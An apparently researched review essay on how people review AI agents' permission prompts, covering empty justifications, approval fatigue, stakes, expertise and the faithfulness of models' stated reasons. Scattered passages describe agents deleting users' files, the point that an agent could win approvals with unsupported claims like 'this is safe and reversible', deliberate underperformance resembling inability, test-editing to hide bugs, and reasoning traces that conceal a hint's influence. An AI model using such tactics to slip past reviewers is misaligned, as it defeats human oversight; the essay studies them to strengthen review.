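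Yan's results also complicate the idea that too many prompts are the main problem. The people who answered all 18 prompts blocked excessive actions most often. Those who set rules answered 10.9 prompts on average and blocked them least often, by about 20 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). Selection could explain part of the high approval rate in the last column, since a "never" rule removes the cases that the person would have refused. But counting those automatic refusals, and the actions that ran automatically under "allow" rules, 148 of 245 excessive actions (60%) still went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they left most decisions until the prompt appeared, when they tended to approve.

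This shows that a shorter list of prompts won't by itself make people examine each one. It isn't evidence against approval fatigue, because eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes are too few to tire anyone. Participants were working through a script for $10 with nothing real at stake, and they might have been more careful with their own bank accounts.

These participants may have done much better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw bad requests more often. Yan's first group blocked 60% of excessive actions when 7 of 18 prompts were bad. Half of the requests Hossain's volunteers saw were unsafe, and they blocked 45% of those with a conventional prompt. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command per session and blocked 13.6%. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in nearly everything else, including how easy the bad requests were to understand. But a study in which half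 the requests are dangerous probably makes reviewers look more alert than they would be at work.

### Approval without a reason

In all three studies, people approved things they probably shouldn't have. The studies can't show that empty reasons make approval more likely, because none of them compared prompts that gave a reason with prompts that gave none.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and didn't recommend approving it. Hossain's conventional prompt only briefly described the action, and a group that also saw the exact details of the command still approved 43% of the unsafe requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether its swapped prompts included any explanation, but every tester saw the same kind of prompt, so the study couldn't have measured an explanation's effect. People evidently approve many bad actions without being given a persuasive reason, so these rates are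 only the baseline for measuring a placebic effect.

Yan's study did give participants some reasons for the assistant's actions. The questions before the task supplied a few, such as that the assistant would look through the person's accounts to help with budgeting. The assistant also talked to participants between actions and may have given others then. Only one excessive action had a description that stated a purpose ("to confirm your flight"), and 88% of people approved it. But that action was also free, harmless and rather helpful, which is enough to explain the approval, so the result doesn't show whether the wording mattered. Yan suggests varying the wording in future experiments.

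The baseline may be typical of everyday use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, reports that most prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line.

Reports of damaged files suggest what such prompts can lead to. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. They judged that the user's part in reviewing contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

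Zhong and colleagues use "uninformative" to mean that the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In their example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt displays a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches it afterwards, and the user answers "yes, and don't ask again" for that type of edit. A short command can be just as opaque, because anybody who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show the script.

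This failure differs from the one in Anthropic's study. The testers could have recognised the dangerous command by reading it, but reading `python3 setup.py` doesn't reveal what the script does. Adding "because this is needed to complete the task" would give the reader no more information, though it might make them more comfortable. None of the 31 reports is evidence that an empty reason did harm, since the category concerns what the command conceals.

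The 31 reports make up 11% of the collection, but that figure doesn't measure how often approvals go wrong. People post about disasters but seldom about near misses, and 83 of the 290 reports describe weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. The individual stories are more useful than the percentages. In one, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could tidy up some duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project.

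### What phone permissions suggest

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the reason an AI agent gives in a permission prompt. The nearest evidence comes from phone apps, which must ask before using the camera or the user's location and may include a reason.

In *Approximate vs Precise*, Berke and Johnson (2026) ran an experiment with 2,579 American Android users that comes very close to testing this question. Each person imagined installing three apps, each of which requested their location. The request gave no reason, a fuller reason, an empty one, or one that mentioned advertising. The empty reason was "Your location is needed for app functionality", which is very similar to "this is needed to complete the task".

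| Allowed access to location | No reason | Fuller reason | Empty reason | Reason mentioning ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper app | 59.1% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| Local news app | 84.5% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Ride-share app | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.7% |

The reasons made no significant difference, and for all three apps the empty reason had a slightly lower approval rate than no reason. The wallpaper app is the most informative case because it doesn't need to know users' locations. Its fuller reason, about improving the service, was also fairly empty. For that app, the 95% interval for the effect of the empty reason runs from about −10 to +4 percentage points, which rules out a placebic effect as large as the one at the photocopier, or even one of 10 points.

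People may not have read the reasons. Only 32% picked the right answer when asked afterwards why the ride-share app had wanted their location. Berke and Johnson again found no significant effect among those who answered correctly, but so few of them had seen the empty reason and refused that this check could hardly have detected one. Participants also only imagined their choices, and the whole survey took about two minutes.

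By contrast, an older experiment found the pattern a placebic effect would produce. Berke and Johnson describe a 2014 study of 772 smartphone users by Tan and colleagues, in which people granted more requests when a reason was present, regardless of its content. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on how apps explain their requests, cites a finding that people were 12% more likely to grant a permission when given a reason, which may well come from the same experiment.

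Apple had introduced these reasons only shortly before 2014, so people may have read them with more interest than they do now. If so, habituation would weaken the effect of all reasons, placebic or not, because people would stop reading them. The difference could also arise because people in 2014 could only accept or refuse, while Berke and Johnson's participants could share a rough location instead.

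*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports another phone experiment, in which 473 people used mock-up apps and granted more permission requests when the app explained why it needed the permission. All of the explanations were informative, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the content or just to being given an explanation. The researchers had also examined real apps and found that about half of the reasons added nothing, stating only that the app needed the permission to "function properly" or something similar.

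In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people four app permission requests each, built from 320 combinations of wording. Some requests named a purpose, such as scanning documents, and others stated only that the app needed the permission "to work correctly". Naming the purpose made people feel better informed but didn't significantly raise approval. Roughly 64% of people approved even the vaguest version. The study had no group that saw requests without a reason, so it is unclear whether people found the vague wording as persuasive as the specific wording or ignored both.

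One addition that did raise approval was a promise that the app would not "collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone". It increased the odds of approval by 43%, which would take an approval rate of 64% to about 72%. Like the nutrition app's assurance of "the best result", this promise is an unsupported claim rather than an empty reason. An agent may therefore gain more approval by adding "this is safe and reversible" to its requests than by adding "this is needed for the task". Adding only a pointer to a privacy policy left approval unchanged but made people feel better informed, even though they had learned nothing from it.

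The phone experiments suggest that a large placebic effect is unlikely for familiar requests, but they are weaker evidence about agents. Most people know why a ride-share app needs their location, so a stated reason adds little. Far fewer know what `git reset --hard` is for, so they might rely on whatever justification comes with it.

### The experiment that is missing

Anthropic's tester study already has most of the necessary parts. It had a realistic stream of prompts, a dangerous command that could do no damage, and over a thousand people. What it lacked was a coin toss to decide what sort of reason each tester would see:

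- no reason;
- an empty reason, such as "because this is needed to complete the task";
- an informative reason, which for the dangerous command would have to disclose the danger, as in "this also removes two branches that nobody has merged";
- a misleading reason, such as a false statement that somebody has already merged the branches.

Every prompt in a session, including the harmless ones, should carry the same kind of reason, because an explanation that appeared only beside the dangerous command would draw attention to it. The misleading group is the exception, because its harmless prompts would need true reasons, like those of an agent that is usually honest. The researchers should also record refusals of harmless prompts, since d′ and c can't be calculated without them. This takes no extra effort because each tester already answers dozens of these prompts. Afterwards, the researchers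 should ask people what the last reason was, as Berke and Johnson did. If hardly anybody remembers, a null result means that people skipped the sentence, not that they read it and disregarded it.

The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so an empty reason could raise approval by at most 14 points, and by at most 5 after 50 prompts. A study using the same commands could find almost no placebic effect simply because approval was already so high. For the same reason, an empty justification probably matters least with the most exhausted reviewers, who would have approved anyway. Commands that about half of the testers approve without a reason would give a much better test. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would then take about 400 people per group, with each person reviewing one dangerous command.

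To measure fatigue properly, the researchers would also have to randomly assign each tester, before the session starts, to see the dangerous command at either the fifth prompt or the sixtieth. Every tester would need enough work to reach the sixtieth prompt, and the analysis would have to include anyone who dropped out. Testing whether an empty reason works better on fresh testers or tired ones would require a larger sample, probably several thousand testers unless the difference were large.

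The basic comparison, between an empty reason and no reason, would be easier to run. If Anthropic had shown no reason to half of its 1,053 testers and an empty reason to the other half, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 86% to 92%, even with approval already so high.

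## Do higher stakes or greater expertise make reviewers examine the reason?

A check costs time on every request, but it pays off only when the action is harmful and the check reveals the harm. A reviewer who would otherwise approve therefore gains by checking when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that a check would reveal this, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the check.

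Suppose that one branch deletion in 1,000 is harmful, that a quick look catches half of the harmful ones, and that a bad deletion destroys $1,000 worth of work. The quick look is worth 1/1,000 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $0.50. If the programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, $0.50 is what 30 seconds costs. A 20-second check is therefore worth making, but a two-minute check isn't, even if it catches every harmful deletion. If these estimates are right, a programmer who approves without looking may be making a sensible choice.

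An empty reason could change the decision in two ways. First, it might lower the reviewer's estimate of p. A programmer who reads "because this is needed to complete the task" and now thinks that only one deletion in 2,000 is harmful will value the check at 25 cents, or 15 seconds of work, so a 20-second check no longer seems worthwhile. This would be a mistake, because a placebic reason is as likely to accompany a harmful request as a harmless one.

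The reason might instead make the check seem already done. The agent appears to have considered whether the deletion makes sense, and the programmer has read something about it, so another look seems unlikely to find anything new. If the programmer's estimate of d falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the check is worth 10 cents, or 6 seconds. An experimenter could tell the two explanations apart by asking people how risky the action is, because their estimate of the risk should fall under the first but needn't under the second.

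The cost model and the script account make different predictions about stakes. In the cost model, the 20-second check is worth making on a request without a reason when the potential loss exceeds about $667. If an empty reason halves the perceived risk, that threshold doubles to about $1,333, so the reason changes the decision only when the loss falls between the two figures. Real reviewers would differ in their estimates, which would make the thresholds less sharp, but the effect should still be largest at moderate stakes. In the script account, people approve familiar requests without weighing anything until something unusual or costly interrupts them.

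| Stakes | Effect of an empty reason if people weigh costs | Effect if people follow a script |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Small, because few people would check anyway | Large |
| Moderate | Largest | Large, unless something interrupts the script |
| High and obvious | Small, because most people check | Small |
| High but not visible in the request | Small, because the stakes seem trivial | Large |

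The photocopier results look more like the right-hand column, because they show an effect for small favours and none for large ones. But people at the copier were deciding whether to wait, not whether to check something, so the cost model doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Cheaper checks and bigger rewards

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a model of this kind in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Wrong routes went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the error.

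In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route. In the smallest (10 by 10), seeing the route made no difference. The model predicts this because solving a small maze takes little more effort than following a line through it. In medium mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see the route, but the result was inconclusive.

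Other participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). The words contained the same information as the line, but checking them meant tracing every step on the maze. These participants accepted wrong exits about as often as participants who had no explanation.

This is the closest the maze experiments come to testing an empty reason. To someone who doesn't trace the steps, a list of directions shows only that the AI has an explanation. If the mere presence of an explanation made people more accepting, overreliance should have risen, but it didn't. The comparison was exploratory, though, and a long list of directions may seem more like work to do than reassurance.

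At the other extreme, the researchers turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit.

In the fourth experiment, all 114 participants solved large mazes, earning a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. Half of them also saw the drawn route, which allows a rough comparison between making a check easier and making it more rewarding. The route reduced overreliance more, by 2.47 on the scale that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, compared with 0.93 for the larger bonus. If the scale is log-odds, as it appears to be, the route cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 12, and the larger bonus cut them by a factor of about 2.5.

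These conditions favor the cost model because the AI was wrong one time in five, every participant had seen it make mistakes during training, and the drawn route exposed every error. A reviewer of permission prompts sees far fewer bad requests, and a justification like "this is needed to complete the task" doesn't make them easier to spot.

### When the reviewer's own money is at stake

Later experiments found that rewards help less when people can't easily check the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the AI's answers were almost always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

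In the fourth of their five experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. A reminder appeared before every question.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI available, no money | AI available, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

Having money at stake made people more careful with the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI and no money at stake. They lost about 6 cents per question on average, and would have lost nothing by declining every time.

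Nobody had told them that the AI was nearly always wrong, so they weren't necessarily being foolish. In another of the experiments, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake. This suggests a limit on what higher stakes can do. Reviewers weigh a possible loss by how likely an error seems, so a reviewer who thinks the chance is almost zero has little reason to check, even when the loss would be large.

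The pattern also held when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, which is closer to how a reason appears in a permission prompt. With money at stake, 7% of responses were "I don't know" when the AI's answer appeared this way, compared with 39% when there was no AI.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar when they gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and secretly controlled whether an AI assistant was right. Rewarding each correct answer and giving feedback improved performance overall, but a faulty assistant still made people less accurate. Time pressure didn't remove the effect either.

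A bonus was no more effective for people checking an AI's work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind paid raters to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Some raters worked alone, and others had an AI assistant that supplied evidence, reasoning and a verdict. The researchers offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

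The bonus slowed people down but did not reduce overreliance. On sentences that the assistant had misjudged, which were also harder for people to judge, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among raters offered the bonus, the odds of rating those sentences correctly were only about a third as high for those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict as for those working alone.

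The reward may have been too hard to win. Average accuracy on the analysed sentences was around 70%, so many raters had little hope of reaching the 80% needed for the bonus, and a bonus that seems out of reach adds little to L. In the maze experiment, by contrast, each correct answer earned 50 cents.

These experiments show how stakes affect reliance on AI, but none compared an empty reason with no reason at different stakes. The copier experiment is still the main evidence on how stakes affect the response to a placebic justification, and that evidence is weak.

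### When somebody else bears the loss

At work, a reviewer usually spends their own time on a check, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a bad deletion would cost a company $10,000, and the programmer expects the resulting blame and extra work to be as bad for them as losing a tenth of that. With the same p and d as before, the company would want the programmer to spend up to five minutes checking, but the programmer has a reason to spend only 30 seconds.

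Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, raised the medical and financial stakes together. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 X-rays. In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and people earned the full £1.50 bonus for reaching 75% accuracy. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and people earned the full £4.50 bonus for reaching 90%. Both bonuses shrank gradually for people who fell short.

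People with more at stake took longer to decide when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate, and they made more errors when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because copying the AI every time would have given them 70% accuracy, too low to earn any of the larger bonus. The same strategy would have earned someone in the low-stakes group about £1.

The result needs replication. It comes from two small groups, and only one of several comparisons of performance was significant. The task's median importance rating was 5 out of 5 in both groups, so participants may not have felt the difference in stakes.

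In Johnson's statistical model, people in the low-stakes group who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, with an odds ratio of 3.09 for each standard deviation of extra time. In the high-stakes group, that ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or almost exactly 1, so extra time didn't help, but it doesn't seem to have done harm either. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that people increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they took.

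Johnson changed the bonus and the patient's prognosis together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A cleaner design would pay the same 50 cents for each correct decision either to the participant or to a stranger. If people check less on a stranger's behalf, relying on an action's seriousness to make reviewers careful would be unwise, because the people most at risk from a bad approval are often not the reviewers.

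### What programmers say they look for

Programmers say they check risky requests more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests.

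These triggers are features a reader can spot at a glance. A programmer who slows down at the word "delete" is responding to a sign of high stakes. The command `python3 setup.py` contains no such sign, even if the script deletes files. So reviewers who care about stakes may still miss a dangerous request that looks ordinary.

Both accounts of the reviewer can explain these answers. An unexpected request is more likely to be harmful, which raises p, and it also breaks the routine that a script depends on. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and because it relies on self-reports, it can't show how people behave. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Anthropic's testers might well have described themselves similarly, but they blocked fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

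About two-thirds of respondents (67.3%) said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task they had given the agent. One interviewee would allow an action if it "makes sense for the task" and would probably decline one that seemed unrelated. That is a sensible test, but an agent can claim to pass it by adding "because this is needed to complete the task", without giving any evidence. A hurried reader might then approve the request without thinking about whether it fits. Nobody asked the respondents about the reasons that agents give, so this is only a plausible way for an empty reason to work.

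Another interviewee, a programmer, described asking an agent "why do you want to delete this?" when it asks to delete something. People in Dolinski's street experiment responded the same way when a stranger gave them an empty reason. If the deletion is justified, the programmer prefers to do it by hand.

Time pressure can make reviewers drop such habits. An interviewee with three hours left before a delivery said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result afterwards. In the cost model, a deadline raises c. If a minute is worth $10 instead of $1, a 20-second check costs more than $3, and the loss would have to exceed about $6,700 to justify the check. Some respondents (42.1%) also said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

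In the survey, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This doesn't show that they care more about other people's losses than their own. A mistake at work can damage their reputation or get them fired, while the files they put at risk in a personal project may have no value.

### Knowing the subject, knowing AI and knowing the routine

"Expertise" covers at least three things that could affect a reviewer in different ways.

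Reviewers who know the subject can check a reason more cheaply and effectively. A novice might need ten minutes, at a cost of $10, to find out what `git reset --hard` does to uncommitted changes, while an experienced programmer already knows. If the check is worth 50 cents, only the experienced programmer should make it.

Knowledge of AI mainly changes a reviewer's estimate of p. A reviewer who has seen language models write confident nonsense should be less reassured by a fluent reason.

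Familiarity with the routine may lower the same estimate. Suppose a programmer has approved n requests without noticing any harm. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is harmful at 1/(n + 2). After about 1,000 requests, this gives the 1/1,000 in the first example. After about 5,000, it gives 1/5,000, and a check that was worth 30 seconds is worth 6. This can happen even if the programmer isn't tired or careless. But if some of those approvals did harm that nobody traced back to them, the estimate will be too low.

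An experienced programmer has all three kinds of expertise at once, so studies that compare "experts" with "novices" can easily mix them up.

### Does experience with AI protect people?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind the Eurovision experiment, has the clearest figures on knowledge of AI. Participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Each person judged 15 students, saw an AI's prediction after each judgment, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 11 of the 15. Seventy-four people saw text explanations, which ChatGPT wrote from figures showing how much each fact about the student had influenced the prediction.

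The table shows how often people who saw the texts switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs. The d′ and c columns are calculated from the published rates, counting a switch as a "yes".

| Experience with AI | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Some | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The 73.3% is a share of the decisions in which the person had been right and the AI was wrong, not the share of people whom the AI misled. Each person made at most four such decisions. Spillner and colleagues don't report how many there were in each group, so 73.3% could be 11 out of 15 or 110 out of 150. They also present the comparison as descriptive, with no significance test.

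Taken at face value, the figures suggest that people with AI experience were mainly more reluctant to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that advantage didn't extend to every format. When the explanation was a bar chart, they switched to wrong answers 59.0% of the time and to right ones 53.0% of the time.

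A statistical model of all the disagreements gives firmer support to part of this. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 among people without AI experience and by about 1.8 among people with it, a significant difference. Self-rated knowledge of the subject made no clear difference, though none of the participants worked in student support.

The same experiment has some bearing on whether an explanation's form matters more than its content. All the explanations contained the same information about which facts had influenced the AI. Texts and bar charts made people significantly more likely to switch than no explanation did, while highlighting the same facts in a table had no significant effect. ChatGPT's texts also supplied possible reasons why each fact mattered. One example suggested that an unemployment rate of 8.9 at enrolment pointed to a fairly stable economy,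 which might have helped the student to find part-time work. This guess, presented as a reason, could have persuaded people without telling them anything reliable.

However, this comparison has a serious weakness. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting were in the first round, where the researchers chose the AI's predictions by hand. The text and bar-chart groups were in the second round, where a real model made the predictions, and its mistakes may have been more convincing. The comparison between people with and without AI experience avoids this problem because both groups saw the same texts in the same round.

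In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people were more likely to follow the assistant if they enjoyed effortful thinking less, were worse at solving unfamiliar problems, or trusted AI more. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't find that enjoying effortful thinking changed the effect of explanations in their largest mazes, perhaps because those mazes were too hard for almost everybody.

### Clinicians with a biased model

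Clinicians have expert knowledge, and the stakes in their ordinary work are high. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help them notice a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

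Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan) describes one biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

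| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased models were informative justifications, not placebic or misleading ones, because they showed that the model was relying on the wrong thing. A clinician who understood them had good grounds to ignore the prediction, yet the group that saw them did only 2.3 points better than the group that didn't. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have been useless or may have undone more than half of the damage from the biased predictions.

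This makes it seem less likely that specialists will see through an empty reason. These clinicians had a visible sign of a fault, which a placebic justification doesn't offer, and most of the harm still remained. But reading a heatmap takes knowledge of AI as well as medicine. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand what the explanation is communicating. Doctors are familiar with bone density, but a coloured patch over a rib doesn't make it obvious that the model is using it to guess the patient's age. A plain sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" might have worked better. The patients were also descriptions on a screen, so nobody's health depended on the answers.

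More specialised readers didn't gain much from heatmaps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. These are averages over all the scans, so they don't show whether the heatmaps helped or hurt when the AI was wrong.

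### Do experts see through empty reasons or skim them?

The main argument that experts examine reasons more closely is that checking takes them less effort. A programmer who knows Git can compare a reason with the command almost at once, and can tell that "because git stores a branch as a pointer to a commit" is irrelevant. A novice might take the same sentence for useful information. Some evidence fits this argument. Explanations didn't change what the ward managers accepted in the shift-planning experiment, and students who said they immediately knew an exam answer judged it best when they had no explanation.

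But knowledge helps only if the expert stops to use it, and routine makes that less likely. Of the practitioners surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably. People may not notice or admit such changes, so the true figures could be higher. In the 1978 letter experiment, physicians seemed, if anything, more responsive to a familiar form than other people were, though the evidence for this was weak.

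Spillner's data show how little people may read when they already agree. The researchers hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer as an attention test. Among those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. It appeared with the easiest case of the set, on which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the study, people took only about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A programmer who has approved thousands of harmless commands will usually expect to approve the next one, and so may give its reason the same quick glance. (The participants weren't being lazy in any costly way. People who decided within two seconds were about as accurate as people who took longer.)

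Greater skill evidently didn't enable the Google DeepMind raters to discard bad advice. By a third wave of experiments, when the pool of raters had more experience of fact-checking, their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Yet on sentences where the AI's confidence was low, showing them its evidence, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than leaving them alone. In the earlier wave, the same kind of help had made no significant difference. This may simply be because the more experienced raters had more correct judgments that bad advice could change.

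That finding concerns a few hours of practice at one task, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to gain experience. It also involves verdicts with real content. Still, it is evidence against assuming that people who are more skilled at a task are better at resisting an AI's account of it.

The two sides of this argument can both be right, because subject knowledge affects how well reviewers judge the commands they examine, while routine affects whether they examine them. A reviewer with better judgment can therefore still stop fewer dangerous commands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert catches 90% of the dangerous commands they examine but examines only one in ten, while a novice catches 30% and examines half. The expert will stop 9% of dangerous commands and the novice 15%.

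They also suggest that expertise should protect people from some empty reasons more than others. Experts should be clearly better at spotting an irrelevant technical remark, because that requires knowledge. But anyone paying attention can see that "this is needed to complete the task" is empty, and novices may pay more attention than experts. To test this, researchers could show programmers commands in a language they use every day and in one they barely know, attaching generic reasons to some and irrelevant technical ones to others. Each programmer would then be an expert on half of the requests and a novice on the rest, and would have reviewed the same number of earlier prompts in both cases.

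## What can a reviewer learn from a model's account of its own action?

A reason is evidence that an action is safe only if it is more likely to accompany a harmless action than a harmful one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 200 (2%) are harmful and 9,800 are harmless, and it attaches "this is needed to complete the task" to 95% of the requests in each group. The sentence then appears on 190 harmful requests and 9,310 harmless ones, so 2% of the requests that include it are harmful, the same share as among all requests.

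Now suppose the reviewer can check a fact, such as whether somebody has merged the branch, that is true of 90% of the harmless requests and 30% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer finds that it is true, the request is one of 8,820 harmless or 60 harmful ones, and the risk falls to about 0.7%. If the reviewer finds that it is false, the request is one of 980 harmless or 140 harmful ones, and the risk rises to 12.5%.

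A reviewer who would approve at a risk of 2% will also approve at 0.7%, so the check pays off only when the fact turns out to be false. Refusing those 1,120 requests would stop 140 of the 200 harmful ones. (It would also hold up 980 harmless ones, at least until somebody looked further.)

If the agent merely asserts the fact, the assertion's value depends on how often the agent makes it when the fact is false. If the agent always mentions the fact when it is true, and asserts it in a share q of the cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is (0.3 + 0.7q) / (0.9 + 0.1q).

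| How often the agent asserts the fact when it is false | Risk after reading the assertion |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.7% |
| One time in ten | 0.8% |
| One time in four | 1.0% |
| Half the time | 1.4% |
| Always | 2.0% |

So a reviewer with no time to check a careful agent's claim can still give it some weight. But an agent can be accurate overall and still make uninformative claims, because its false claims may be concentrated in the harmful requests. For example, the same misreading can lead it to pick the wrong branch and to say that the branch has been merged. If the agent asserts the fact falsely on every harmful request where it is false, but never on a harmless one, it makes 9,020 assertions, of which 98.4% are true. Of those assertions, 200 are on harmful requests, so the risk after reading one is 2.2%, slightly higher than before.

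A longer explanation is also no better than a single sentence if all of it rests on the same misreading. If the reviewer checked three independent facts, each as informative as the merged branch, the risk would fall to under 0.1%.

### Does the stated reason have to be the real one?

A justification can be true without being the agent's actual reason for acting. For many requests this doesn't matter. If deleting a branch won't lose anyone's work, for example, the reviewer doesn't need to know why the agent chose that branch.

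An agent's real reasons matter when the same action could be fine or harmful depending on its purpose. An agent that edits a failing test may have found a mistake in the test, or it may be hiding a bug. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, concludes that highly destructive actions would usually be recognisable from the actions alone, but that a model deliberately doing poor work can look just like one that lacks the ability.

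Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cause. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers look for any mention of it in the reasoning trace. (A switch doesn't prove this, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.)

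In a widely cited 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would acknowledge a hint that had changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the same study's figure below 20%, so the rate seems to depend on which hints are counted. In both accounts, the models usually didn't mention the hint.

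A model's account of its reasoning can look like a proper argument even when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. The researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. A reader would have taken the derivation for independent confirmation of the hint.

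*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) bears more directly on the likelihood ratio, because it compares the step-by-step reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning stayed highly similar, and only GPT-4o's differed significantly when its answer did. If a model gives nearly the same argument for "yes" and "no", reading the argument does little to show which answer is right. However, arguments with similar wording can still differ in an important way, as when two calculations differ only in a minus sign.

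A model can give an unfaithful account of its action without trying to deceive. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, it partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is valid but isn't what it had done.

Hint tests can also exaggerate how unfaithful traces are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for words about the hint can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no influence. Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

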